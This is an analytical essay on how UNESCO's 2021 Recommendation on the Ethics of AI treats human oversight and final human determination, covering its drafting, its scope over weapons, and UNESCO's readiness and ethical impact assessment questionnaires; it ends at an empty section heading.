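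GPD's view of human oversight follows from this. If human rights are the measure, then a human being should decide whenever a decision seriously affects someone's rights, and a rule confined to life and death covers "a very narrow set of circumstances". GPD's example was the sentencing of a person convicted of a crime. Nobody dies when a program proposes eight years in prison instead of four, so the rule on final human determination would not have applied. (The draft's rule on judges, which GPD did not mention, called for human oversight but did not require the judge to make the last decision.)

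GPD proposed two levels of protection. When an AI system's decisions seriously affect a person's human rights, final human determination should be "required (or available)". The words "or available" would let an organisation automate a decision if the person concerned could then obtain a human one. When the impact is smaller and a human decision may not always be feasible, there should still be oversight and accountability. GPD also objected that the draft had about 100 detailed policy recommendations and no order of priority, so human oversight was lost among advice such as encouraging museums and galleries to use AI.

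The April article also helps to date the extension of paragraph 26. It quotes the latest draft, which UNESCO had revised after the states' written comments, and the draft's sentence on life and death is still the experts' wording. Apparently, the comments of 48 governments had not changed the threshold, and the delegations added irreversible decisions between the end of April and 25 June. The changes to paragraphs 35 and 42 could date from either stage. The timing is consistent with GPD's criticism having had an influence, but it does not show that it did, since delegations had been proposing amendments to the later paragraphs during the April session.

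The June text largely addresses the sentencing example. Time spent in prison cannot be undone, so a final human determination should apply to a sentence. The staff review in paragraph 38 resembles the "available" human decision that GPD had been willing to accept, but it offers only an option to make submissions, which is weaker than an entitlement to a new decision.

On 3 August GPD published a second article, on the final text. It welcomed the references to human rights law, the sentence on social scoring and mass surveillance, and the words "As a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems", which it saw as a less restrictive approach to human oversight. But it concluded that this language "isn't strong enough". In its view, the text should have made clear that human determination and oversight are necessary wherever an AI decision may produce legal effects or have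 serious implications for human rights.

This verdict is too harsh on one point. GPD quoted only the new sentence in paragraph 36 and did not mention the wider threshold in paragraph 26, the change that covers its own example. Its broader objection still holds, because many decisions with legal effects are formally easy to reverse. For example, an authority that wrongly stops a family's housing benefit can restore it with back payments, so on a literal reading paragraph 26 may not apply. The family could have lost its home in the meantime, which is hard to reverse, but someone would have had to foresee that before the program ran.

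GPD's August demand would cover automatic speeding fines and routine tax assessments, since both have legal effects, and few governments would have an official decide each one. In April GPD had allowed for cases where a human decision is not feasible, but it dropped that exception in August. A test based on serious effects on a person's rights, with a human decision available on request, would have been easier for governments to accept and would have covered the housing case.

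The General Conference took up the draft in November 2021. According to *UNESCOのAI倫理勧告* (2022), a set of slides on the Recommendation by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省), Russia, China and others proposed further technical amendments there. Many countries welcomed the draft, and the Conference adopted it without substantive change.

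## What the adopted text requires

The General Conference adopted the paragraphs on human oversight in November 2021 without changing the text the delegations had agreed in June. Paragraph 35 covers who is responsible for an AI system, and paragraph 36 covers how far people may leave decisions to one. Paragraph 26, on proportionality, and paragraph 123(e), on health care, each add a rule on who must make a decision. These two rules do not quite agree with paragraph 36.

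### Paragraph 35: making someone answerable

Under paragraph 35 of UNESCO's text, member states should ensure that it is always possible to assign ethical and legal responsibility for any stage of an AI system's life cycle to a person or an existing legal entity. A state has to arrange its laws and institutions so that a court, a regulator or an injured person can hold someone responsible, but it does not have to do so itself. Suppose a hospital's triage program sends home a patient who should have stayed. The state has met this requirement if the patient can find out who supplied, tested and decided to use the program, and if the law makes at least one of them answerable. The state falls short if the supplier and the hospital each disclaim liability in a confidential contract that no court can review.

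Ethical responsibility is harder to establish. A company can act badly without breaking any law, and the Recommendation contains no procedure for determining whether it has. A state could perhaps rely on professional codes of conduct, or on public inquiries, which can criticise people who have committed no offence.

Because paragraph 35 covers "any stage" of an AI system's life cycle, it depends on the traceability rule in paragraph 43. A fault that enters a system with its training data may cause harm years later, after the developer has sold the system and the buyer has adapted it, and nobody can trace such a fault without records.

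The second sentence of paragraph 35 extends human oversight beyond individuals to "inclusive public oversight". The text does not define this phrase, but other paragraphs suggest what it may cover. Paragraph 47 lists the groups that should take part in governing AI, including human rights institutions, equality bodies and groups for young people. Under paragraph 53, ethical impact assessments should include external review and, where appropriate, be open to the public. Under paragraph 62, oversight authorities should monitor the social and economic impact of AI systems that states acquire for sensitive uses such as policing and welfare.

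All of this concerns a system as a whole. An equality body with the full figures can see that a benefits program rejects twice as many claims from one district as from another, while an official who approves one claim at a time cannot. This adds to individual oversight but does not replace it, because an equality body does not decide individual cases and so cannot make the human decision that paragraph 26 requires.

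Paragraph 62 also covers the courts. Kaushik (2021), in *UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, asked whether a data protection authority can oversee an independent judiciary and whether its work would overlap with that of the higher courts. The difficulty is real but limited, because the authority would monitor the effects of a program, while appeals against particular judgments would still go to the higher courts.

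### Paragraph 36: ceding control in "limited contexts"

Paragraph 36 allows people to rely on AI systems "for reasons of efficacy", and the decision to cede control "in limited contexts" remains theirs. The clause is mainly about who decides to cede control. The limit on contexts appears only in passing, and no sentence forbids ceding control in other contexts. The natural reading is still that the drafters meant "limited" as a restriction, since the word would otherwise have no purpose.

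The text does not specify what makes a context limited. The limits could plausibly concern the task, the period or the stakes. A port that lets software assign berths overnight has ceded control of one task for a few hours. A ministry whose program receives every application, opens investigations and sets the penalties has ceded control of most of its work, and would have trouble calling that limited. Between these cases, an organisation that automates in small steps may adopt fifty tools that each handle a narrow task but together leave the staff with little to decide. Paragraph 36 applies to each decision to cede control separately, so a government could allow every step without considering the steps' combined effect.

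Because the clause leaves the decision to cede control with people, it fairly clearly bars a program from handing a task to another program unless a person has authorised it to do so. The drafters probably did not have this case in mind in 2021, but their wording covers it.

Under the paragraph, people may give up control to an AI system within limits, but the system can never replace their "ultimate" responsibility and accountability. The last sentence further limits what control they may give up: "As a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems."

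### Three rules of different strength

The Recommendation therefore has three rules on decisions that people should keep for themselves, and each has a different scope and strength.

| Paragraph | Decisions covered | Rule | Wording on exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | Life and death | People should not cede them to AI systems | "As a rule" |
| 26 | Life and death, and decisions that are irreversible or difficult to reverse | "Final human determination should apply" | None, but the verb is "should" |
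| 123(e) | Diagnosis and treatment in health care | Humans take the final decision | "Always" |

The treatment of a sprained ankle comes under "always", while a decision to abandon the search for a missing climber comes under "as a rule". The strength of the rules therefore does not depend on the stakes. The most likely reason is that medicine already has licensed professionals who make such decisions, so a strict rule requires little change there, whereas paragraph 36 has to apply to every field.

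Under paragraph 123, member states "should pay particular attention in regulating" AI in health care, including by ensuring that humans always take the final decision. "Always" therefore describes what the regulation should require. States "should" write that regulation but are not required to, and the paragraph does not bind hospitals directly. Paragraphs 26 and 36 do not specify who has to ensure that a human decides, although under paragraph 9 all actors in the life cycle should respect the principles.

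Paragraphs 26 and 36 are hard to reconcile. Ceding a decision means letting the system make it without a human deciding that particular case. Paragraph 26 seems to require a human to make the final determination in every life-and-death case. If it does, no such decision is ever ceded, and the words "as a rule" in paragraph 36, which imply exceptions, have no effect. Otherwise, paragraph 26 is less strict than it seems.

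Paragraph 26 is better read as normally requiring a final human determination, and an organisation would need a strong reason to depart from this. The paragraph provides that the use of an AI method "must not" violate or abuse human rights, but that final human determination "should" apply, and the drafters presumably intended the difference. The words "as a rule" in paragraph 36 make the same point explicitly.

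The contextual assessment in paragraph 11 of the Recommendation provides a procedure for departures, though its drafters do not seem to have intended it for this purpose. It requires any limitation on human rights to have a lawful basis and to be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. Life is a human right, so anyone relying on an exception for life-and-death decisions should normally have a basis in law first, and a hospital manager's memo would not provide one.

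This does not help with paragraph 123(e), because "always" allows no exception for strong reasons. An implanted defibrillator, for example, detects a lethal heart rhythm and gives a shock within seconds. A modern one that classifies rhythms may well be an AI system under the broad description in paragraph 2. No person decides on each shock, and the patient would die if the device had to wait for a human decision. Read literally, paragraph 123(e) would require states to effectively ban such devices, although paragraph 121 asks them to use effective AI systems to protect the right to life.

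The decision about treatment is the cardiologist's choice to implant the defibrillator in this patient and set the heart rate at which it fires. That choice is the final human decision, and the device carries it out. This reading is safe in medicine but dangerous elsewhere, because a ministry could use it to argue that the official who approved the settings of a deportation program had made the final determination for everyone the program later selected. Unlike the cardiologist, who considered the individual patient, the official had not looked at any of the people selected. A determination made in advance should count only if the person making it has considered the individual case.

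The best candidates for a legitimate exception are cases in which no human could decide in time and the machine acts to prevent a death, under conditions people set beforehand. Saving money is not enough, because the sentence on life and death comes directly after the permission to cede control for reasons of efficacy, and it would add nothing if efficacy justified an exception. The hard case is a shortage so severe that the alternative is no decision at all. After an earthquake, twelve dispatchers may face ten thousand calls, and software that ranks the calls will in effect decide who gets an ambulance. Paragraph 11 could justify this for as long as the emergency lasts, but the text does not settle the matter, so a government would have to argue for it.

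### Explanation, review and liability

Several other provisions support these rules, mostly by giving people ways to respond to a decision. Under paragraph 38, people should be "fully informed" when AI algorithms inform a decision or provide its basis, so the paragraph applies even if an official made the final decision. They should then be able to ask for the reasons and put their case to a staff member "able to review and correct the decision".

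Those last words are the only ones in the Recommendation about the authority of a person who checks a decision. They exclude a call centre whose staff can only read the decision back to the caller. But the reviewer may be the official who approved the decision, there is no deadline for the review, and the decision stays in force in the meantime. AlgorithmWatch's praise for the rights of affected people was generous, since the paragraph no longer presents these options as rights.

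Paragraph 40 sets a lower threshold for explaining a decision than paragraph 26 sets for human determination. Under paragraph 40, an AI application should provide a meaningful explanation with any decision whose impact on the end user is not "temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low risk". The drafters presumably used "end user" to mean the person affected, though the end user of a welfare program is strictly the caseworker. Paragraph 26 calls for human determination when a decision is irreversible or difficult to reverse. An organisation should therefore explain, without being asked, a decision that falls between "easily reversible" and "difficult to reverse", but it does not have to put that decision before a human. Many administrative decisions probably belong in this group.

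Paragraph 127 says states should make it easy for users to tell whether they are interacting with a living being or an AI system "imitating human or animal characteristics". Users should also be able to refuse such an interaction "effectively" and ask for a human to step in. This would let someone ask for a person from the start when dealing with a benefit office's chatbot or a care robot shaped like a seal. It does not cover a program that scores claims in the background, because that program imitates nobody and has no conversation to refuse. The paragraph also refers only to requesting a human, though on a generous reading "effectively" applies to the request as well, so an office whose telephone nobody answers would not comply.

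Paragraph 42 concerns liability for decisions "based in any way on an AI system". Because of the phrase "in any way", a supplier cannot avoid liability by labelling its product as advice, nor can an authority that followed the advice avoid it by blaming the supplier. Each is liable according to its role. The paragraph does not specify whether a company should pay for harm it could not have foreseen, so national law has to settle the standard of fault.

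Oversight and accountability depend on being able to reconstruct what happened. Under paragraph 43, "technical and institutional designs" should ensure that people can audit AI systems and trace their workings. Of all the principles on oversight and accountability, this comes closest to a requirement for engineers. In a welfare office, it would mean logging which version of the program produced a score, which caseworker saw it, and whether she changed the result. Without that log, a harmed claimant can show that the office made an error but not whose error it was.

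Paragraph 43 also calls for mechanisms of oversight, impact assessment, audit and due diligence, including protection for whistle-blowers. That protection may matter more than it seems. If caseworkers approve everything the program proposes, the records will contain a human decision in every case, and only the caseworkers will know that they did not judge the cases themselves.

### Four decisions under the text

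The provisions are easier to judge when applied to particular decisions.

| Decision | Should a human decide the case? | Paragraphs that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two patients gets the last ventilator | Yes, always | 123(e), 26, 36 |
| The length of a prison sentence | Yes | 26, 63 |
| Stopping a welfare payment | Only if the cut is difficult to reverse | 26, 38, 40, 62 |
| Sorting email into a spam folder | No | 36, 42 |

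The ventilator comes under all three rules. The "always" of paragraph 123(e) applies because the decision determines whether a patient receives treatment. A hospital's objection that allocating scarce equipment is a matter of resources would be unconvincing for the same reason. The program may still estimate each patient's chance of survival, since paragraph 123(e) acknowledges that AI systems can assist. But the hospital may not adopt a policy that the patient with the higher score gets the ventilator and leave the rest to the software, because the committee that adopted the policy would have considered patients in general and neither of these two.

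Paragraph 26 requires a human determination for a prison sentence because nobody can give back the time served. Paragraph 63 adds safeguards for judges' use of AI. If the penalty is death, paragraph 36 also applies because the sentence is then a life-and-death decision. Paragraph 26 would not require a human determination for most fines, because the court can refund them.

The welfare cut is the hardest to classify, since back payments do not restore a home the family has lost. The wording of paragraph 26 also disadvantages the claimant. It says a human determination should apply when a decision "may" involve life and death, so a possibility is enough, but an irreversible impact has to be "understood". An agency that has not thought about the consequences can therefore truthfully say that it did not understand them to be irreversible.

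A fair reading would classify cuts by what the household loses before the agency can correct a mistake. Stopping the payment that covers the rent is difficult to reverse, while reducing a supplement by a few euros after a reported pay rise is not. If the agency decides that paragraph 26 does not apply, it may automate the cut. The claimant then has the explanation and the review by a member of staff, and oversight authorities should monitor the program because paragraph 62 names welfare among the uses sensitive for human rights. These protections are useful, but they all take effect after the money has stopped.

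Paragraph 36 works for the spam filter as the drafters must have intended. The email provider has chosen to cede control of a narrow task, the user can look in the spam folder, and someone remains liable if the filter does damage. Formally, the provider should also be able to justify using AI, though it is unlikely to be asked. The classification changes if similar software removes posts from a public platform. Paragraph 113 then requires that users quickly learn the reasons for the removal and have a way to appeal, but it does not require that a person hear the appeal.

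### What the text leaves out

The Recommendation does not define human oversight, so readers have to infer its meaning from the rules, and their interpretations differ. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which compares countries' AI policies, summarizes the principle as "Maintain human decision-making, not just algorithmic". This summary leaves out public oversight, and it is too strict because paragraph 36 permits people to cede control.

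Other instruments are more specific. The *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (2024) quotes the European Union's AI Act, under which people must be able to oversee a system effectively while it is in use, with suitable interface tools. The catalogue itself describes oversight as monitoring the system, interpreting its output, making the critical decisions and intervening to prevent harm. *Towards an International Legal Framework for Lethal Artificial Intelligence* (Gomes Beirão and Wouters, 2024) compares UNESCO's text with three others, including the Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention, whose explanatory report mentions human review of a decision either before or after it takes effect. UNESCO's text does not specify the timing of review, except that a "final" determination ought to come last.

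The Recommendation also does not specify what the overseer should know, how much time a case should get, or whether the overseer may overrule the system without having to justify it to a superior. The closest provisions concern other people or other purposes. Paragraph 38 gives authority to the staff member who reviews a complaint. Under paragraph 63, states should strengthen the capacity of judges, and under paragraph 131, UNESCO can help train officials in impact assessment. Paragraph 51 comes closest to addressing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Under it, governments, companies and civil society should investigate how AI-based recommendations affect people's "decision-making autonomy". The delegations thus treated the problem as a subject for research and set no conditions for the people exposed to it.

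A caseworker may have ninety seconds per file, be unable to see why the program flagged it, and have to write a report whenever she disagrees. Her decision arguably does not satisfy paragraph 26, because a determination requires that someone actually decide the case, and she is in no position to. This seems the right way to read the word, but no court will enforce that reading, and a government that reports a human decision in every such case would not contradict the text.

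The Recommendation also does not require that anyone be able to stop an AI system, although COMEST's 2017 report on robotics had already named the off switch as a means of control. Under paragraph 57, the closest provision, public authorities should assess their existing and proposed AI systems and prohibit the use of any that would violate the state's human rights obligations. This is a decision to withdraw a system after an assessment, and it does not require that anyone be able to halt the system while it is acting. The police guidance that Gomes Beirão and Wouters discuss, published in 2023 by INTERPOL and a UN crime research institute, goes further by recommending that forces verify that their systems have the functions needed for people to "remain in charge during use".

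The Recommendation does not explicitly require an off switch, though an engineer could infer the need for one from paragraph 25, which calls for risk assessment and measures to preclude harm. The document covers everything from scheduling software to robots, so it could hardly require one for every system. But it could have required one for systems used in the decisions that paragraph 26 singles out, where the harm is by definition hard to undo.

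### Whether the rule reaches weapons

The last sentence of paragraph 36 is not limited to any field, so on its face it applies to a weapon that selects and attacks people without an operator's approval. But the Recommendation names no military use, and the words "weapon", "military" and "defence" do not occur in it. The nearest expressions are "security and policing" and "dual use" (technology with both civilian and military applications), in the list of ethical issues in paragraph 2.

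The case against including weapons rests on paragraph 1, which limits the text to ethical issues "within UNESCO's mandate". Paragraph 3 lists the central domains of that mandate as education, science, culture, and communication and information. The delegations had deleted "weaponization" from the list of issues in 2021. Under paragraph 137, UNESCO should respect the mandates of other UN bodies and avoid duplicating their work. Governments already discuss autonomous weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A speech reproduced on the Center for AI and Digital Policy's page *United Nations and Artificial Intelligence* fits this division of labour. The speaker names the principles on autonomous weapons agreed under that treaty and the UNESCO text as two separate starting points for global rules on AI.

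The preamble supports the opposite reading, since it recalls that UNESCO exists to contribute to peace and security. But UNESCO is to do this by promoting collaboration through education, the sciences, culture and communication, and limiting armaments is not obviously a form of that. Under paragraph 5, one of the Recommendation's aims is to stimulate "the peaceful use of AI systems". Kaushik thought this probably referred to warfare and added that it "needs elucidation". The phrase could mean that the Recommendation discourages military uses, or equally that it covers peaceful uses and does not address others.

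Gomes Beirão and Wouters, international lawyers at KU Leuven, read the Recommendation broadly. They acknowledge that it does not mention autonomous weapons, but conclude that its principles require human control over them in law enforcement, defence or any other setting. In their reading, the requirement of final human determination in paragraph 26 "excludes the use of fully autonomous weapons". They mention the mandate clause but do not consider whether it undermines this conclusion, which is the weak point in their argument.

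Comparison with other instruments gives them some support. The Council of Europe's convention expressly excludes matters of national defence, and the EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds comparable exclusions across its sample of national frameworks. States evidently know how to exclude their armed forces from an AI text, and UNESCO's text has no such clause. The reply is that it didn't need one, because paragraph 1 already confines the text to UNESCO's mandate, and few governments would think that mandate includes their armies.

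Automated Decision Research's *Artificial intelligence and automated decisions* (2022) comes closest to the narrow reading, although its publisher is the research arm of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, which would have most to gain from the wide one. The report places the Recommendation in "the non-military sphere", and on accountability it quotes paragraph 35 rather than the sentence about life-and-death decisions. It argues that governments that recognise the dangers of automated decisions in civil life have validated similar concerns about weapons. This treats the Recommendation as a precedent for rules on weapons rather than as such a rule itself. The report also explains that paragraph 35 would be hard to apply to targeting because civil rules rely on the rights of affected people and on scrutiny by public bodies, neither of which works well in a military setting.

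The wide reading is much stronger for police weapons. Paragraph 2 lists policing among its issues and paragraph 62 lists law enforcement among the sensitive uses, so governments cannot easily claim that police work is outside the text. As Gomes Beirão and Wouters point out, any rules that governments agree under the weapons treaty would not apply to police work, because the law of armed conflict does not apply outside armed conflict. In Texas in 2016, police used lethal force with a remote-controlled robot. That use satisfies paragraph 26 because a person made the decision, but a robot that chose for itself when to fire would not. Paragraph 26 may be one of the few international texts, binding or not, that cover such a robot.

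Even on the wide reading, the rule would settle less than campaigners want. A weapon that fires unless an operator objects within a few seconds is not fully autonomous. Gomes Beirão and Wouters, discussing the OECD's principle on human determination, argue that an ability to intervene after a malfunction may not satisfy human rights law if nobody has to approve lethal force beforehand. UNESCO's "final human determination" seems to require more than an ability to intervene, but the text does not define the phrase, so a defence ministry could describe the operator's silence as a determination.

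Human Rights Watch objects to autonomous weapons in almost the same words as UNESCO's sentence, arguing that machines would make "life-and-death determinations" without understanding the value of a human life. But campaigners for a ban did not think the Recommendation had achieved one. When UNESCO's members adopted it, a campaigner quoted in Common Dreams' *UNESCO Members Adopt First Global AI Ethics Agreement* (2021) called it a good step and listed a ban on killer robots among the steps still needed. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told UN News (2025) that international law should ban machines with fully delegated power to take human life. The Recommendation is voluntary and could not have created such a ban, so neither statement settles what paragraph 36 covers.

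Outsiders also could not easily check whether armed forces follow the rule. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, governments often regulate military AI through unpublished instruments, so nobody can tell from the public record whether a rule is unpublished or does not exist.

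## How UNESCO turned the principle into assessment questions, 2022–2023

The Recommendation gave UNESCO the task of providing governments with two assessment methods. The *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) is a questionnaire about a whole country, and the *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is one about a single AI system. UNESCO launched both in Prague on 13 December 2022 and published them as booklets the following year. The *Ethical Impact Assessment* has a section on human oversight, but no question in the *Readiness Assessment Methodology* mentions human oversight by name.

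### The mandate and Russia's objections

In paragraph 49 of the Recommendation, UNESCO undertakes to develop the readiness assessment for "interested Member States" and to support them in developing a method for ethical impact assessment. Paragraph 131, in the chapter on monitoring, lists both again, but only as ways UNESCO "can contribute", and omits the word "interested". It adds that the impact assessment should be based on rigorous scientific research and international human rights law. It also lists a third method, for measuring whether a state's AI ethics policies achieve their objectives.

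At the June 2021 session, Russia objected to the delegations' draft. According to UNESCO's rapporteur, it wanted both tools to be available only "upon request". It also argued that the monitoring chapter overemphasized evaluation, "which is not for UNESCO to do", and that such a long chapter was premature for such a new subject. It wanted "ethical impact assessment" in lower case in paragraph 49, presumably because capitals made the method look like an established institution. Russia had not submitted these amendments earlier, so the chair declined to open them for discussion, and Russia reserved its position.

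Many other states disagreed, arguing that UNESCO already set standards, built capacity and developed methods. They also thought the new phrase "interested Member States" was enough to guarantee that UNESCO would work only with willing governments. UNESCO's Assistant Director-General for Social and Human Sciences added that practical tools were part of its mandate and had many precedents.

"Interested" is looser than "upon request". Under the annex to the readiness assessment, UNESCO's field offices and headquarters can help identify countries, alongside any requests from governments, so UNESCO can propose an assessment to a government that never asked for one. The government can still decline, and the assessment would be hard to carry out without its support because the work depends on access to its ministries.

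Russia's point about evaluation was stronger than the other delegations acknowledged, because a report on whether a country's laws are adequate is an evaluation, whatever UNESCO calls it. UNESCO reduced the problem by giving a national team a large part in the work and saying it would not rank countries, although it expects the results to provide "comparative information".

### How the readiness assessment works

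UNESCO's staff drafted the readiness assessment, and more than 20 outside experts revised it in five groups, one for each of its dimensions. The dimensions are legal and regulatory, social and cultural, scientific and educational, economic, and technical and infrastructural. The assessment begins with five general questions, such as which ministries are responsible for AI.

Some questions require numbers, such as the share of the population that uses the internet, the number of AI patents per head and the distance to the nearest data centre. UNESCO expects to take many of these numbers from public databases. The other questions are mostly about laws and policies. For example, the team reports whether the country has a data protection law and, if not, whether one is in development. Sub-questions cover the law's contents. UNESCO also asks more than twenty times whether anyone has assessed the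 effectiveness of a particular law or policy. For those items the country reports its own evaluation, which partly addresses Russia's objection.

An independent consultant or research organisation conducts the assessment with the support of a national team. Ideally, this team includes a specialist from a UNESCO field office, the national commission for UNESCO, the ministry in charge of AI, other ministries, academics, civil society and business. If money is short, one consultant may cover several countries. UNESCO accepts that the team may not be able to answer every question, as long as it gathers enough information for each category. The team has no place set aside for people who have been refused a benefit or a loan through an AI system, so civil society organisations would have to speak for them.

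The work begins with a launch event, where UNESCO trains the team. The team may meet halfway through to look for missing data, and a wider group can comment on a draft report at a concluding workshop. UNESCO then publishes the final report on its online observatory, along with a roadmap drawn up in consultation with the government. The roadmap sets out the institutions the country needs to build or strengthen. A government can ask for a new assessment later to track its progress.

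### What the readiness assessment covers on human oversight

The phrases "human oversight", "human determination" and "life and death" do not occur in any of the questions. These are the items that bear on the subject, most of them indirectly:

| Item | What the country reports | Connection with human oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Whether it plans to implement the Recommendation, through an ethics commission or otherwise | Could cover every principle |
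| 1.3 | Whether it informs people when AI systems "profile or make decisions about them" in public services | Notice of automated decisions |
| 2.2.1.1.9 | Whether its AI strategy requires impact assessments before deployment in certain domains | An occasion to examine oversight |
| 2.2.1.2 | Whether it has binding AI rules or softer ones, such as procurement guidelines | Could include a rule on human decisions |
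| 2.2.2.2.11 | Whether it has a data protection authority or officer, and with what mandate | Public oversight |
| 2.2.4.1.2 | Whether buying an AI system needs special approval | A human decision before control is ceded |
| 2.2.5.1.2 | Whether people can use freedom of information law to learn how public bodies use AI | Public oversight |
| 2.2.6.1.2 | Whether people must sometimes be told that they are interacting with an AI system | Notice |
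| 2.2.6.2 | Whether a law or policy provides for monitoring, redress and remedy for harm caused by AI | Attribution of responsibility |
| 2.2.6.2.2 | Whether regulators or courts can request information about a system's inner workings | Public oversight and attribution |
| 2.2.7.1.3 and 2.2.7.1.4 | Whether the law on harmful online content defines the responsibility of online intermediaries, and what it is | Attribution, for online content only |
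| 2.2.8.1 | Whether it has a programme to improve digital skills in the public sector | Competence of the people who oversee |
| 3.2.4.1.2 | Whether its digital health policy mentions AI | Could include who decides on treatment |

Item 1.3 comes closest to the principle, but it assumes that AI systems may make decisions about people in public services. A government could fully answer UNESCO's question by reporting that a program decides on benefits by itself and that every claimant receives a letter about it.

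The assessment also has few items on responsibility. Apart from a general question about which ministries are responsible for AI, only the items on online intermediaries concern who is responsible for what. Item 2.2.6.2, on redress, is closer to paragraph 35 because redress presupposes that someone owes it. But a government can describe its complaints procedure without stating whether the supplier or the public body would be liable.

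The gap is most surprising in health, because paragraph 123(e), on diagnosis and treatment, is the Recommendation's strictest rule on who decides. The readiness assessment has four sub-questions about a country's digital health policy, covering its effectiveness, AI, mental as well as physical health, and children, but none concerns who makes the final decision. None of the eleven sub-questions on data protection covers decisions made solely by automated means, which EU data protection law restricts.

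UNESCO describes the readiness assessment as a "macro level instrument". How well a person oversees a program depends on details that a national questionnaire cannot capture, so UNESCO had good reason to leave out questions about screens and workloads. That does not explain the missing questions on law, because paragraphs 35 and 123 are addressed to member states. UNESCO could have covered paragraph 123 with one question, asking whether the country's law requires a human to take the final decision on medical treatment.

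The omission probably comes from the questionnaire's structure. UNESCO organized it around the "dimensions" of readiness in paragraph 49, such as infrastructure and education, rather than the ten principles. Privacy, sustainability and diversity fitted easily into those dimensions and became categories. Human oversight spans law, health, education and procurement, and UNESCO gave it no category.

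A country's report can still cover human oversight, because UNESCO encourages the team to go beyond the sub-questions and add details that would reveal strengths or problems. A consultant who knows the Recommendation could discuss final human determination under binding rules (2.2.1.2) or redress (2.2.6.2), and recommend a law on it in the roadmap. Whether a report covers human oversight therefore depends a great deal on who writes it.

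### How the ethical impact assessment works

The ethical impact assessment is mainly for officials who are buying an AI system, though companies can use it too. The officials answer what they can and send the remaining questions to bidders or the chosen supplier. UNESCO wants them to begin at the design stage and to revisit the assessment regularly once the system is in use. It encourages governments to publish the completed assessment but does not require them to, and it sets no pass mark.

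The team should use the opening questions to establish, before going further, that the Recommendation does not prohibit the project, that using AI is proportionate to the aim, and that there are suitable plans for consulting the people affected. The rule on final human determination comes up in question 2.3.3, where the team reports whether the expected impacts are irreversible or difficult to reverse, or could involve life-and-death decisions. UNESCO's two examples are "setting prison sentences or determining medical treatments". This supports reading paragraph 26 as requiring a final human determination for prison sentences.

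However, if a team answers "yes" to question 2.3.3, on whether the system could make irreversible decisions, it moves to the next question without having to name the person who will make the final determination. If the system could be used for social scoring or mass surveillance, the team must describe its safeguards. UNESCO introduces this part by quoting the rule among uses of AI that the Recommendation "prohibits", so a "yes" to question 2.3.3 ought to have consequences too.

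### The questions on human oversight, in order

Section 9, which covers the principle, starts by summarizing paragraphs 35 and 36. The summary includes responsibility and public oversight but leaves out the permission to cede control and the sentence against ceding life-and-death decisions. UNESCO adds the warning, missing from the Recommendation, that human oversight has to be "meaningful and effective", because people who oversee a system can introduce their own bias. It cites research on judges who sentence poor defendants with the help of risk assessments.

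Seven questions follow. UNESCO does not specify which answers are unacceptable, so the failures in the third column are inferences from the Recommendation.

| Question | What the team reports | What would count as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 9.2.1 | Whether the model changes or acquires abilities from data in the field | It does, and nobody tests or approves the changed version |
| 9.2.2 | Whether the system replaces an older computer system, replaces people or adds functions | It replaces the people who made the final decision in cases under paragraph 26 |
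| 9.2.3 | How the organisation preserved the knowledge of people who used to do the task, and how far they took part in developing the system | They took no part, and nobody left can judge a case without the system |
| 9.2.4 | Whether the system has authority to make decisions that affect people and, if so, whether there is "meaningful human oversight before it takes effect" | It has that authority without such oversight, and the decisions are hard to reverse or concern life and death |
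| 9.2.5 | Whether it is always possible to attribute ethical and legal responsibility to a person or existing legal entity, and who bears it in the team | It is not possible, or the team cannot name anyone |
| 9.2.6 | Whether a human can override the system's decisions, who has that authority, and what biases may result | Nobody can, or only the supplier's technicians can |
| 9.2.7 | Whether there is a risk of relying on the system so heavily that human autonomy suffers | There is a risk and no remedy, or the team denies the risk without evidence |

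Question 9.2.4 is the most useful of these because it places human review before a decision takes effect, whereas the Recommendation leaves the timing open. A "no" is not always a failure, since some systems, such as spam filters, need no prior approval.

But the question also has a loophole. The part about meaningful oversight applies only if the system has the authority to make decisions. The supplier of a program that produces scores will answer that the program has no such authority, because officials decide, and the team then skips the only question about whether human oversight is meaningful. It would be better to ask how often officials depart from the score.

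In Question 9.2.7, UNESCO asks for the team's opinion on automation bias. Before the system is in use, the team can only guess. Afterwards, it could compare how often staff reject the system's output with the system's known error rate, but UNESCO does not ask for either figure.

Several stronger questions on oversight appear elsewhere in the document. In section 10, on transparency and accountability, the team reports whether the system can make decisions that the people in charge "lack expertise or competence to critique, modify or override" (10.2.1.6). A "yes" is a clear failure, since a person who cannot criticise a decision cannot determine it. The team must also name whoever reviews complaints and give the time limits for reviewing them and for correcting a decision. The Recommendation sets no such limits. Other questions concern an audit trail of every decision, the monitoring of staff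 who can override the system, and how quickly the organisation can withdraw that power from someone.

UNESCO also partly makes up for the missing off switch. For each harm it expects, the team has to describe "the extreme cases that would warrant immediate stopping of the AI system". This at least makes officials consider, before they buy the system, when it should be stopped, but they don't have to say who could stop it or how long that would take.

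The annex contains a scale that UNESCO could have used to define "difficult to reverse" in paragraph 26. UNESCO adapted it from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for AI and data science. Harm has "very low" remediability if it may be irreversible, such as death or a long-term illness. Remediability is "low" if people can overcome a harm, such as economic loss or worsening health, only with serious difficulty and lasting effects. These two levels closely match "irreversible" and "difficult to reverse". But UNESCO does not connect the scale to question 2.3.3, so a team could answer that no impact is difficult to reverse, then rate a harm's remediability "low" in a table several pages later.

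The scale is less suitable for harms that the Recommendation rules out. UNESCO gives a system that "can take final healthcare decisions for patients" as an example of a negative impact on human oversight. The team is then supposed to rate how serious and likely this impact is and propose ways to mitigate it. Paragraph 123(e) reserves those decisions for humans, so the right response is to redesign the system or not to buy it.

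### A ministry that ranks welfare claims

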